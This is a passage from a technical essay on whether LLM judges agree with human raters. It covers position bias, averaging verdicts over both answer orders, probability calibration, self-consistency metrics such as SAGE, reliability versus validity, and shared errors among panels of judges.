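Different models certainly differ in $m$, so balance should be a poor guide to which model is the better judge. Norman and colleagues' results for 21 judges support this on MT-Bench, where the Spearman correlation between balance and Cohen's kappa is only 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini was within 0.013 of an even split but had the lowest kappa, 0.376, while DeepSeek V3.2 was 0.094 away and had the third highest, 0.486. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the correlation between kappa and the same balance figures is 0.61,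 probably because stronger models tend to have less position bias as well as better judgment. Prompts for a single model may differ less in $m$ than models do, so this is only indirect evidence about ZEPO.

### A judge with its scale upside down

Some judges do have a negative $m$. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate the toxicity of chatbot replies to online shoppers. Its agreement with human ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.539. When they reversed its scores, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4, alpha rose to 0.391.

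This mistake is easy to understand because the instruction asks the judge to rate the "toxicity" of a reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means not toxic at all. The model got the direction wrong much of the time even though the instruction defines every score.

The judge scored one reply at a time, so it could not show position bias between two replies. If someone used its scores to choose the less toxic of two replies, their order would not affect the verdict. With the replies in random order, the verdicts would be perfectly balanced, but the judge would usually choose the more toxic reply.

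Replacing the instruction with the longer guidelines written for the human raters fixed the problem, and the same model reached an alpha of 0.644. These guidelines define 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best, which may explain the improvement. This was a bigger change than a paraphrase, but it shows that wording can change the sign of $m$. That effect is far larger than most position biases, and balance would not detect it at all.

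### When an even split is the wrong target

With the shorter instruction, Qwen 3.5 9B also had a negative alpha for toxicity, −0.398, but here the reason was that it gave nearly every reply a 1 or a 2. A search for an even spread of scores would detect this skew, but an even spread is the wrong target because people gave mostly 4s and 5s.

Pairwise data can have the same problem if the order isn't random. RewardBench, a widely used set of good and bad answers, lists the good answer first in every pair. So does CALM, the collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues used. Both teams shuffled the answers before testing their judges. Without shuffling, a perfect judge would always answer A and get the worst possible balance, −0.5, while a judge that guessed at random would look ideal.

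A developer could easily create a milder version by always listing a new system's answer first and the old system's second. Suppose people prefer the new system on 90% of questions, and the judge has $m = 1$ and no position bias. The judge picks the new system 77% of the time, so it looks unbalanced. To even the split, a prompt would have to shift the judge by about 0.87 towards the second answer, which would lower its accuracy from 84% to 59%.

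Shuffling solves this problem without extra calls to the judge. Showing every pair in both orders is better still, because it makes the split exactly even rather than even on average.

### Averaging over both orders

If the judge sees each pair in both orders anyway, the two answers can be combined into one verdict. The judge's averaged probability that X is better is

$$P(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(A \mid X \text{ first}) + p(B \mid Y \text{ first})\big].$$

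Suppose the judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.95 when X comes first and 0.85 when Y comes first. The average for X is (0.95 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.55, so X wins, even though the judge answers A both times and its answers look like pure position bias. Averaging cancels out a constant preference for the first position, so X wins whenever the judge gives A a higher probability with X first than with Y first.

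Zhou and colleagues tested this correction with Llama-3 8B on News Room, with and without their search. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Quality | Seed | ZEPO | Seed, both orders | ZEPO, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
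| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Averaging with the original seed prompt beat ZEPO on all four qualities. Adding ZEPO's search to averaging raised the average by another 0.03, but only informativeness and coherence improved. The researchers fairly describe the two methods as complementary, but the table also shows that averaging is the better choice for someone who can use only one.

Averaging over both orders can beat even a perfectly balanced prompt, partly because the judge evaluates each pair twice. In the signal-and-shift model, a search that only removes $c$ can't raise accuracy above $\Phi(m)$, which is 84% when $m = 1$. Averaging also removes $c$, and if the noise in the two orders is independent, it raises accuracy to $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,m)$, or 92% for the same $m$. If the judge makes the same mistakes in both orders, accuracy stays at 84%. Real judges are presumably somewhere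 in between.

Averaging doubles the number of calls. But ZEPO used 21,000 calls to tune the instruction for one News Room quality, so the search takes fewer calls overall only if the judge then makes more than 21,000 comparisons. Averaging is also easier to set up. The ranking code that ZEPO builds on, cambridgeltl's *PairS*, has it as an option called "calibrate".

This all requires the judge's probabilities. If a judge returns only a letter, the two verdicts either agree or cancel out. If a cancelled pair counts as half right, the expected accuracy is the average of $\Phi(m+c)$ and $\Phi(m-c)$, the same as with a single random order. A judge with $m = 1$ and $c = 2$ would still have an accuracy of 58%, and about 84% of its pairs would cancel out if the noise is independent.

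Some recent judges come close to this on certain tasks. In the SummEval comparisons in *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave biased verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second text in both orders on 794 of them and the first text in both orders on one. For those 794 pairs, the letters alone give no information about which summary is better.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same loss affects rankings of AI systems. It uses a logistic version of the model above, in which a judge's *sensitivity* is how strongly its choices respond to differences in quality. Let $D$ be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the probability that it picks the second. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders removes its preference for a position, but for texts of similar quality, its apparent sensitivity is then only about $1 - D^2$ times the true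 value. A judge that picks the first of two equally good texts 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, so it appears only about 36% as sensitive as it is.

Their remedy is to estimate each judge's position bias together with the quality of the systems, which requires no human labels. On MT-Bench, this ranked GPT-4 first, in line with human votes, whereas a model without a position-bias term ranked Claude v1 first. But the adjustment doesn't work for every judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first text more than 99% of the time, and its estimated sensitivity on held-out questions was still zero after the adjustment.

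### What can imbalance mean after averaging?

Zhou and colleagues also averaged over both orders for a set of paraphrases, with Llama-3 8B judging coherence on SummEval. The decision rates moved much closer to one half, but agreement with people still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43. They report that the upside-down U remained, and conclude that balance matters even after averaging.

The second finding is puzzling because the number of SummEval comparisons suggests that the data included every pair in both orders. If so, the judge prefers the same text each time after averaging, and each pair contributes one A and one B. The decision rate is then exactly one half for every prompt, which leaves no imbalance to plot.

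The comparisons in the plot may have come from a different sample, with each pair shown in only one order. The remaining imbalance would then depend on how often the summaries the judge prefers came first. If the order was random, that is mostly luck. If it followed the order of the systems in the dataset, the imbalance would reflect which systems the judge favours, and an even split would be no better than any other.

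Exact ties are another possible explanation. ZEPO's formula counts A only if its probability is strictly higher, so a tie counts as B. If the judge can barely tell the summaries apart under a given prompt, that prompt could produce more ties, and so look unbalanced and agree poorly with people. Imbalance would then be a sign of a weak signal. Counting the ties would be an easy check, but nobody seems to have published the count.

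The remaining range in agreement, from 0.26 to 0.43, matters more. Averaging has already cancelled any constant position bias, so in the model this difference must come mostly from $m$. Paraphrases evidently change how well the judge detects quality, which contradicts an assumption ZEPO depends on. The difference of 0.17 is about as large as ZEPO's gain for the same judge and quality, from 0.24 to 0.40. Someone who averages over both orders could therefore still gain a lot by choosing the right paraphrase, but would need a criterion that tracks $m$.

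### Correcting the probabilities with CalibraEval

Another option is to correct the probabilities from a single order. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this without human labels in *CalibraEval*. Their method addresses preferences for both position and letter, which are easy to confuse because A usually comes first. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that both effects vary from model to model and recommended testing them separately.

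For a sample of pairs, the method records the probability of the letter A in three layouts:

| Layout | First line | Second line | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: text X | B: text Y | $s_0$ |
| Lines swapped | B: text Y | A: text X | $s_1$ |
| Texts swapped | A: text Y | B: text X | $s_2$ |

If the judge had no preference for a position or a letter, $s_1$ would equal $s_0$, because A still refers to X, and $s_2$ would equal $1 - s_0$, because A now refers to Y. The method looks for a function $g$ that makes the corrected probabilities satisfy these conditions as closely as possible, by minimising

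$$\sum_i \big[g(s_0^i) + g(s_2^i) - 1\big]^2 + \big[g(s_0^i) - g(s_1^i)\big]^2 - \lambda\big[g(s_0^i) - g(s_2^i)\big]^2.$$

The last term rewards functions that distinguish between the two texts. Without it, $g = 0.5$ for every input would satisfy both conditions perfectly but be useless. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They also require that $g$ never decreases, so raising the original probability of A can't lower the corrected probability.

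In the earlier example, where A had a probability of 0.95 with X first and 0.85 with Y first, $g$ might turn 0.95 into 0.6 and 0.85 into 0.4. Both corrected answers then favour X. The only effect on the verdict is to move the cutoff for answering A from 0.5 to about 0.9. In the signal-and-shift model, this amounts to subtracting an estimate of $c$, which would leave an inverted judge inverted.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with known preferences. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the correction. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo.

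| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | PreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 65.8 → 68.1 | 67.1 → 70.6 | 83.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.1 → 64.3 | 65.6 → 68.6 | 80.7 → 83.9 |
| ChatGPT | 65.3 → 67.1 | 72.7 → 73.0 | 85.6 → 86.0 |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by an average of 1.8 points. The judges also became more consistent across the layouts, though GPT-4o had little room to improve, and its average Fleiss' kappa went from 78.1% to 78.5%.

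These results test the signal-and-shift model. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 82% when one letter was correct and 48% when the other was. Solving for the two unknowns gives $m = 0.44$ and a shift of 0.48, so the model predicts an accuracy of 67.0% once the shift is removed. The actual accuracy was 67.1%. Over all nine cases, the model predicts an average gain of about 1.2 points, which is most of the actual improvement.

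After estimating $g$ from the sample, the method needs only one call for each new comparison, instead of the two needed to average over both orders. The sample can be small. With a tenth of the test data, ChatGPT got more than 85% of the improvement it got with all the data. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with order averaging, so it isn't clear how much accuracy is lost by judging each pair only once, as ZEPO also does.

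They did test the simplest alternative, which was to tell the judge to avoid position bias and be as objective as possible. This lowered average consistency for five of the six models. For ChatGPT, kappa fell from 40.7% to 35.0%. Lukassen and colleagues also told every judge to ignore the order, and all eight typed decision models still had a position bias. A developer who sees a lopsided decision rate should correct the probabilities or average over both orders before adding another instruction to the prompt.

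The newest general-purpose models may not need any of these corrections. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 more verdicts per hundred than a rerun did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 21 more for the original GPT-4o. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6. The typed decision models were more sensitive to order, with up to 24 extra changes per hundred, but averaging over both orders changed their accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points. On the same questions, taken from public preference datasets, the 2026 models still disagreed with the reference labels 20% to 28% of the time, mostly for reasons other than order.

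## Does a judge that is consistent with itself agree with people?

A judge that often contradicts itself is probably not a good judge, but making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it agree with people more. When researchers compare different models, the ones that contradict themselves more also tend to make more errors. A prompt search compares prompts for one model, and there the relationship can disappear or reverse.

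### Three kinds of consistency

Anyone with unlabelled texts can measure three kinds of consistency:

- *Repeat consistency* is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge runs the same prompt again.
- *Order-swap consistency* is the share of pairs on which the same text wins in both orders.
- *Transitivity* can be measured by counting *cycles*, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The cycle rate is the number of cycles divided by the number of ways to choose three texts. A judge that tosses a coin for every pair produces cycles in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles.

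Order-swap consistency is a stricter test than balance. A judge that picks whichever text comes first on half the pairs, and whichever comes second on the other half, is balanced but fails every swap. Judges vary widely on this test. When eleven models compared research proposals in *Ideation Arena* (2026), GPT-4o kept its verdict after a swap on 45.0% of pairs, and the other ten did so on 70.6% to 92.5%.

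But a judge that always prefers the longer text passes all three tests, and so does one that always prefers the text people like less. Any judge that scores each text once and prefers the one with the higher score is automatically transitive.

### SAGE

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark that evaluates judges by consistency alone. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question, and it may call a tie.

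Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when $i$ comes first and $j$ second, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. SAGE's first score is the share of pairs on which the two orders conflict:

$$\mathrm{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}].$$

The researchers call this intra-pair instability, though *reversal rate* is plainer. Their second score, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts one would have to change to turn the full set into a consistent ranking, with ties allowed:

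$$\mathrm{TOV} = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}^{O}],$$

where $p_{ij}^{O}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. A simpler name for this is the *repair count*.

Suppose there are just three answers, so the judge gives six verdicts, and people rank the answers X, Y, Z. Here are four possible judges:

| Judge's verdicts | Reversal rate | Repair count | Errors out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
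| X beats Y and Y beats Z in both orders, but between X and Z the first one shown wins | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, in both orders | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Z beats Y, Y beats X and Z beats X, in both orders | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Every pair is a tie | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last two judges have perfect scores and get everything wrong.

SAGE has an easy set, where the answers come from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, where all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the thirteen judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest reversal rate on both sets, 7.2% on the easy set and 25.0% on the hard set. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 22.1% to 57.3%. So the reversal rate depends heavily on how similar the answers are, as well as on the judge.

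In practice, SAGE mostly measures order-swap consistency, because the repair count adds little information beyond the reversal rate. Every reversed pair needs at least one change, so the repair count can't be lower than 15 times the reversal rate. On the hard set, the thirteen judges needed an average of 6.57 changes per question, and at least 6.19 of those were for reversed pairs. On the easy set, the figures were 2.27 and 2.21.

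Feng, Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with the judges' error rates on two labelled benchmarks. One was a part of LLMBar in which the wrong answer is written to look appealing. The other was 599 questions from RewardBench2. The table gives Spearman correlations across the thirteen models.

| SAGE score | Errors on LLMBar | Errors on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.80 | 0.89 |
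| Repair count | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Thirteen models is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 is roughly 0.45 to 0.94. Still, this is good evidence that SAGE can help someone choose between models without labels. The correlation is unsurprising, because the models range from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate.

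### Do contradictions set a lower bound on errors?

Feng, Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the correlation. They argue that a judge must make at least as many errors as its repair count, since correct verdicts would not contradict each other.

The argument is valid if people's verdicts form a consistent ranking. The repair count is the distance from the judge's verdicts to the nearest consistent ranking, so people's ranking must be at least that far away.

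People's combined verdicts may not form a consistent ranking, even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank the answers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority verdicts form a cycle. A judge that matched the majority on every pair would have a repair count of 2 and no errors.

Even when the bound holds, it is too loose to be very informative about a fairly consistent judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repair count on the hard set was 4.1 out of 30, so its error rate there would be at least 14%, but it could be much higher. For a judge with no contradictions, the bound is zero. That would include the judge in the work by Janusko and colleagues that rated toxicity on a reversed scale, if someone used its scores to compare replies. A search that minimised either SAGE score could also succeed by finding wording that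 makes the judge call more ties.

The bound doesn't directly explain the correlation with RewardBench2, because the error rates there came from a different task, in which the judge picked the best of four answers.

### Why a correlation across models may not hold across prompts

The table below shows invented results for three models, each tested with three prompts. Each cell lists the reversal rate, then the error rate.

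| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8%, 14% | 10%, 12% | 12%, 10% |
| Medium | 18%, 24% | 20%, 22% | 22%, 20% |
| Weak | 28%, 34% | 30%, 32% | 32%, 30% |

With any one prompt, the more consistent models are more accurate, and the Spearman correlation between consistency and accuracy is 1. Over all nine combinations of model and prompt, it is 0.8, about the same as SAGE's correlation with LLMBar. But for each model on its own it is −1, so choosing the most consistent prompt here always gives the least accurate one.

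This could happen if one prompt leads the judge to apply a crude rule, such as preferring the answer with more detail, while another leads it to check whether the details are right. The crude rule gives clear verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. Checking is harder, so the judge's verdicts may change more often even though more of them are right.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that GPT-4o had fewer cycles than the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. But when the prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict, pairwise rankings became more accurate and less transitive. Somebody selecting for transitivity would therefore have chosen the stronger model but dropped the reasoning, making the rankings less accurate.

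Feng, Wang and colleagues tried two additional prompts with Qwen3 4B and concluded that the wording made no material difference to SAGE's scores. That stability is an advantage in a benchmark for ranking models, but if paraphrases barely change a judge's consistency, a search for better prompts can't use it to choose between them. One small judge and two extra prompts are limited evidence, but *ELSPR* (2025) cites a similar result from Xu and colleagues, who tried six prompt templates and did little to reduce intransitivity.

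SAGE could detect quite small differences between prompts, since the reversal rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.0015 over ten runs with Qwen3 4B. A full run takes 19,500 calls and costs under 7 dollars with a cheap model, so scoring 25 candidate prompts would cost less than 175 dollars. But we lack evidence that a small gain in consistency between two paraphrases brings any gain in accuracy.

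Larger changes to the prompt did affect consistency, but a change that made one model more consistent could make another less so. When the researchers told judges to give a verdict without an explanation, DeepSeek-V3's reversal rate on the hard set fell from 46.7% to 34.9%, while Qwen3 30B's rose from 41.3% to 64.9%.

### Fixing the criteria for each question

Feng, Wang and colleagues suspected that judges contradict themselves because they apply different criteria to different pairs. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for all of that question's pairs. On the hard set, the reversal rate fell by 16.1% and the repair count by 11.0%, in relative terms.

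This change is promising because it needs no labels and makes the verdicts easier to explain. But the experiment measured only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts became more accurate. For example, a rubric that rewards thoroughness could make a judge prefer long answers more consistently.

Reversed pairs account for about 94% of the average repair count on the hard set, so a 16.1% fall in reversals should have cut the count by about 15%. The count fell by less, which suggests that other contradictions, such as cycles, became more common. This makes sense because a reversed pair can be repaired in either direction, so it can hide a cycle that becomes visible once the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

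### Are people any more consistent?

Twenty graduate students also judged the answers to 50 SAGE questions. Their verdicts conflicted between the two orders of the answers on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted less often in both sets. Feng, Wang and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard.

That conclusion goes too far because the human figures include disagreement between people, while the model was compared only with itself. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could remember their earlier answer. As a result, two students with stable but different tastes would look inconsistent.

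The result supports the weaker claim that one person's verdict on two similar answers is a noisy label. The usual remedy is to ask several people and combine their verdicts. The result also weakens the argument for a lower bound on errors, because the students' own repair count on the hard set was 6.5 out of 30.

### Does removing contradictions bring a judge closer to people?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted the cycles of four judges on 30 SummEval articles with eight summaries each. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of summarisation systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are the results for coherence:

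| Judge | Cycle rate | Articles with a cycle | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 0.07 |

The judge with the most cycles agreed least with people, but the one with the fewest came third out of four in agreement. With only eight systems to rank, the top three judges differ by one or two pairs of systems, so their order means little.

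Gupta and Kumar stress that low average cycle rates hide contradictions on many individual articles. This is partly because eight summaries can form 56 sets of three, so even a rate of 0.8% means nearly one cycle for every two articles. A low cycle rate also doesn't rule out position bias. If the systems always appear in the same order, a judge that always picks the first summary ranks them in that order and never produces a cycle.

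They also tried removing the cycles by finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Compared with counting wins, tau rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for Llama, fell from 0.71 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini, and stayed the same for the other two. On this small sample, removing the cycles had no consistent benefit.

Their second diagnostic is the *prediction set*, a range of scores likely to contain the human score. They use half the texts to find a margin that covers at least 90% of the differences between the judge's scores and people's. If the margin is 1, a judge's score of 4 becomes the set 3 to 5. Setting the margin requires human scores, so the method isn't label-free.

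Wider sets tended to go with larger errors (Spearman correlation 0.576 over 1,918 observations). Most of that relationship came from pooling four qualities, because the judges made larger errors on some qualities than on others, and larger errors lead to wider sets. Within each quality, the correlations were only 0.34, 0.16, 0.15 and −0.01. The table of models and prompts has the same problem, since its strong overall correlation did not help in choosing within a group.

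Gupta and Kumar argue that the width of a judge's set reflects how hard an article is to judge, because different judges often give wide sets for the same articles. But once the margin is fixed, the width depends only on the judge's score. With a margin of 1, a score of 5 gives a set of two values, and a score of 4 gives a set of three. Different judges' sets could therefore be similarly wide just because the judges gave similar scores.

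*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has more encouraging results. It keeps the instruction the same and changes how the verdicts are combined. In the baseline, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts become a tie. TrustJudge instead averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Zhou and colleagues did, with a tie as a third possible verdict.

The table shows how often a set of five answers contains a contradiction, and how often the verdict on a pair exactly matches the reference, before and after the change.

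| Judge | Sets with a contradiction | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |

Contradictions fell by at least two-thirds and accuracy rose for every judge. The judges whose contradictions fell the most also gained the most accuracy.

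However, ties probably explain much of both improvements. Wang and colleagues found that most of the contradictions involved ties, for example when X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X beats Z. The exact-match score also counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner. If the baseline ties on 10% of pairs and the reference has a winner for each, tossing a coin for those pairs would raise exact match by about five points. A comparison with random tie-breaking would show how much TrustJudge improves on that.

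### Repeating the same score

Repeat consistency is the weakest of the three criteria. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared their average scores with those of nine people.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
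| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 |

The judge that was more consistent with itself gave scores further from people's. The confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap considerably, but those for the average errors don't. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, which repeating the same prompt could not reveal.

The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. Judges may do better on the longer, more competent answers they usually see. The nine raters agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. The results also varied by subject. Llama's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics.

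Newer models show a similar gap between consistency and agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas for novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict after an order swap at least 89.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. Yet they agreed exactly with people at almost the same rate, 63.7% and 65.0% respectively.

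A judge can also be stable because it misses differences that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts slightly to change either the style alone or the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, seven judges averaged 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They detected when a claim became broader but mostly missed when one became more definite. Consistency tests reward judges for ignoring changes in style but can't measure whether they respond to changes in meaning.

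### Reliability puts a ceiling on validity

Psychologists distinguish between a test's *reliability* (how free its scores are from random error) and its *validity* (whether it measures what it should). Charles Spearman worked out how the two are related.

Suppose each of the judge's scores $X$ is a stable part plus random error, and the same is true of the human scores $H$. The reliabilities $r_X$ and $r_H$ are the shares of variance that come from the stable parts. If $\rho_T$ is the correlation between the stable parts, the correlation one observes is

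$$\rho(X, H) = \rho_T \sqrt{r_X\, r_H} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_X\, r_H}.$$

A judge with a reliability of 0.49 can't have a correlation above 0.7 with human scores, even if those scores are perfectly reliable. Very inconsistent judges therefore can't agree closely with people. High reliability raises the maximum possible correlation but doesn't ensure agreement. In Tiwari's study, the reliability of the nine raters' average was 0.996, and the judges' reliability must also have been close to 1, so the maximum was nearly 1. Llama's correlation was only 0.275, and almost all of the shortfall was due to a low $\rho_T$.

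The formula also shows how a search for consistency can choose a prompt that agrees less with people. Suppose human scores are perfectly reliable. A prompt with a reliability of 0.6 and a $\rho_T$ of 0.8 has a correlation with people of 0.62, while one with a reliability of 0.95 and a $\rho_T$ of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.49. The search would choose the second prompt because its reliability is higher.

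Averaging several runs is a safer way to reduce random error because it doesn't change what the judge measures. If the errors of $k$ runs are independent, averaging them raises reliability from $r$ to $kr / (1 + (k-1)r)$. Averaging four runs of the first prompt would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.86 and its correlation with people from 0.62 to 0.74.

### When a reliability score describes the texts

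Estimating reliability without labels is harder than it looks. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points. Zhu built the answers from those points, so the correct verdicts were known.

KR-20, a common label-free statistic, measures how well the items on a test agree with each other. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, it was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so even a flawless judge would have scored only 0.52. The value depended mostly on how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely.

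*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge is consistent across prompts and has a reliability above 0.7 before comparing it with people. Doing the easier checks first is sensible, but Zhu points out that reliability also depends on the texts, so a good judge could fall below a fixed threshold like this when the texts are similar in quality.

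In a prompt search, the judge reads the same texts with every candidate prompt, so the spread of the texts can't favour one prompt over another, but the pattern of the judge's mistakes can. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but it was higher because the errors clustered in particular questions and answers. A prompt that made the judge lenient towards whole answers, instead of making it check each point, could therefore raise KR-20 while adding errors.

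Running the same prompt again isn't a good alternative. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge's scores were identical on both runs, which gives a reliability of 1.000 however good or bad the judge is. Zhu proposes running several wordings of the instruction on the same texts and estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from the wording. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In 200 simulated studies of a judge that always gives the same scores under a fixed wording, the middle 90% of reliability estimates ran from 0.667 to 0.988. Even a precise estimate would only show how much the choice of wording matters. Zhu concludes that measuring how often the judge is right under any wording requires correct labels.

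## Does a panel of judges that agree with each other agree with people?

Comparing a judge with other judges might reveal mistakes it makes every time, because models from different companies presumably have different faults. Running one judge repeatedly can't reveal these mistakes. Another way to tune the judge prompt is therefore to rewrite it until a panel of judges gives the same verdicts. The label-free criterion is the panel's *consensus*, measured for example by Krippendorff's alpha with the judges as raters.

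In the most careful test so far, rewriting disputed instructions clearly raised consensus among the judges on only one of three datasets, and it didn't detectably raise agreement with people on any of them. Methods that adjust or retrain the judges have better results, but less of that improvement is due to consensus than it first appears.

### When does agreement imply accuracy?

Suppose two judges each match people's preferences on a share $a$ of pairs, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always make the same ones. The share of pairs on which the judges agree is

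$$G = 1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\phi).$$

If the judges' mistakes are independent, agreement depends only on accuracy. Two judges that are right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, and two that are right 80% of the time agree on 68%. So if a new prompt raises agreement from 58% to 68%, it has made the judges more accurate, provided they do better than chance.

But agreement also reaches 68% if accuracy stays at 70% and $\phi$ rises from 0 to 0.24, so the rate of agreement can't show whether $a$ or $\phi$ has changed. Agreement can even rise while accuracy falls. With an accuracy of 60% and a $\phi$ of 0.5, the judges agree on 76% of pairs. A new prompt could have this effect by leading both judges to use the same crude rule, such as preferring the summary with more numbers in it.

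### How many mistakes do judges share?

Real judges share a lot of mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

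$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges with the same average correlation, 0.391, could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Item difficulty explains little of that shortfall, at least when measured by how much people disagreed with each other. On a pairwise preference task, the nine judges were again worth about two independent ones.

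When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. That is still well above 72%, so a verdict is more likely to be right when the judges agree on it. But agreement may not show which prompt is better, because a new prompt can change how many mistakes the judges share.

More recent judges have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language model judges repeated another model's mistakes on medical conversations 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Two differently configured panels picked the same winner in all 36 tests on which both were unanimous, yet the kappa between each configuration and the actual results was only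 about 0.2.

### Editing the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim tested consensus as an objective in *Agreement Without Alignment*, in October 2026. They started from the scoring guides, or *rubrics*, that three benchmarks had written for human annotation. Their procedure treats a clause on which judges disagree as one that probably needs clarifying:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality into separate clauses.
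2. Five judges mark every clause as passed, failed or not applicable for a set of development texts, with a short reason.
3. A program computes how often pairs of judges disagree on each clause. Five judges form ten pairs, so if three judges pass a text and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.
4. The program selects the most disputed clauses, taking at most half of the clauses for each quality and never more than five.
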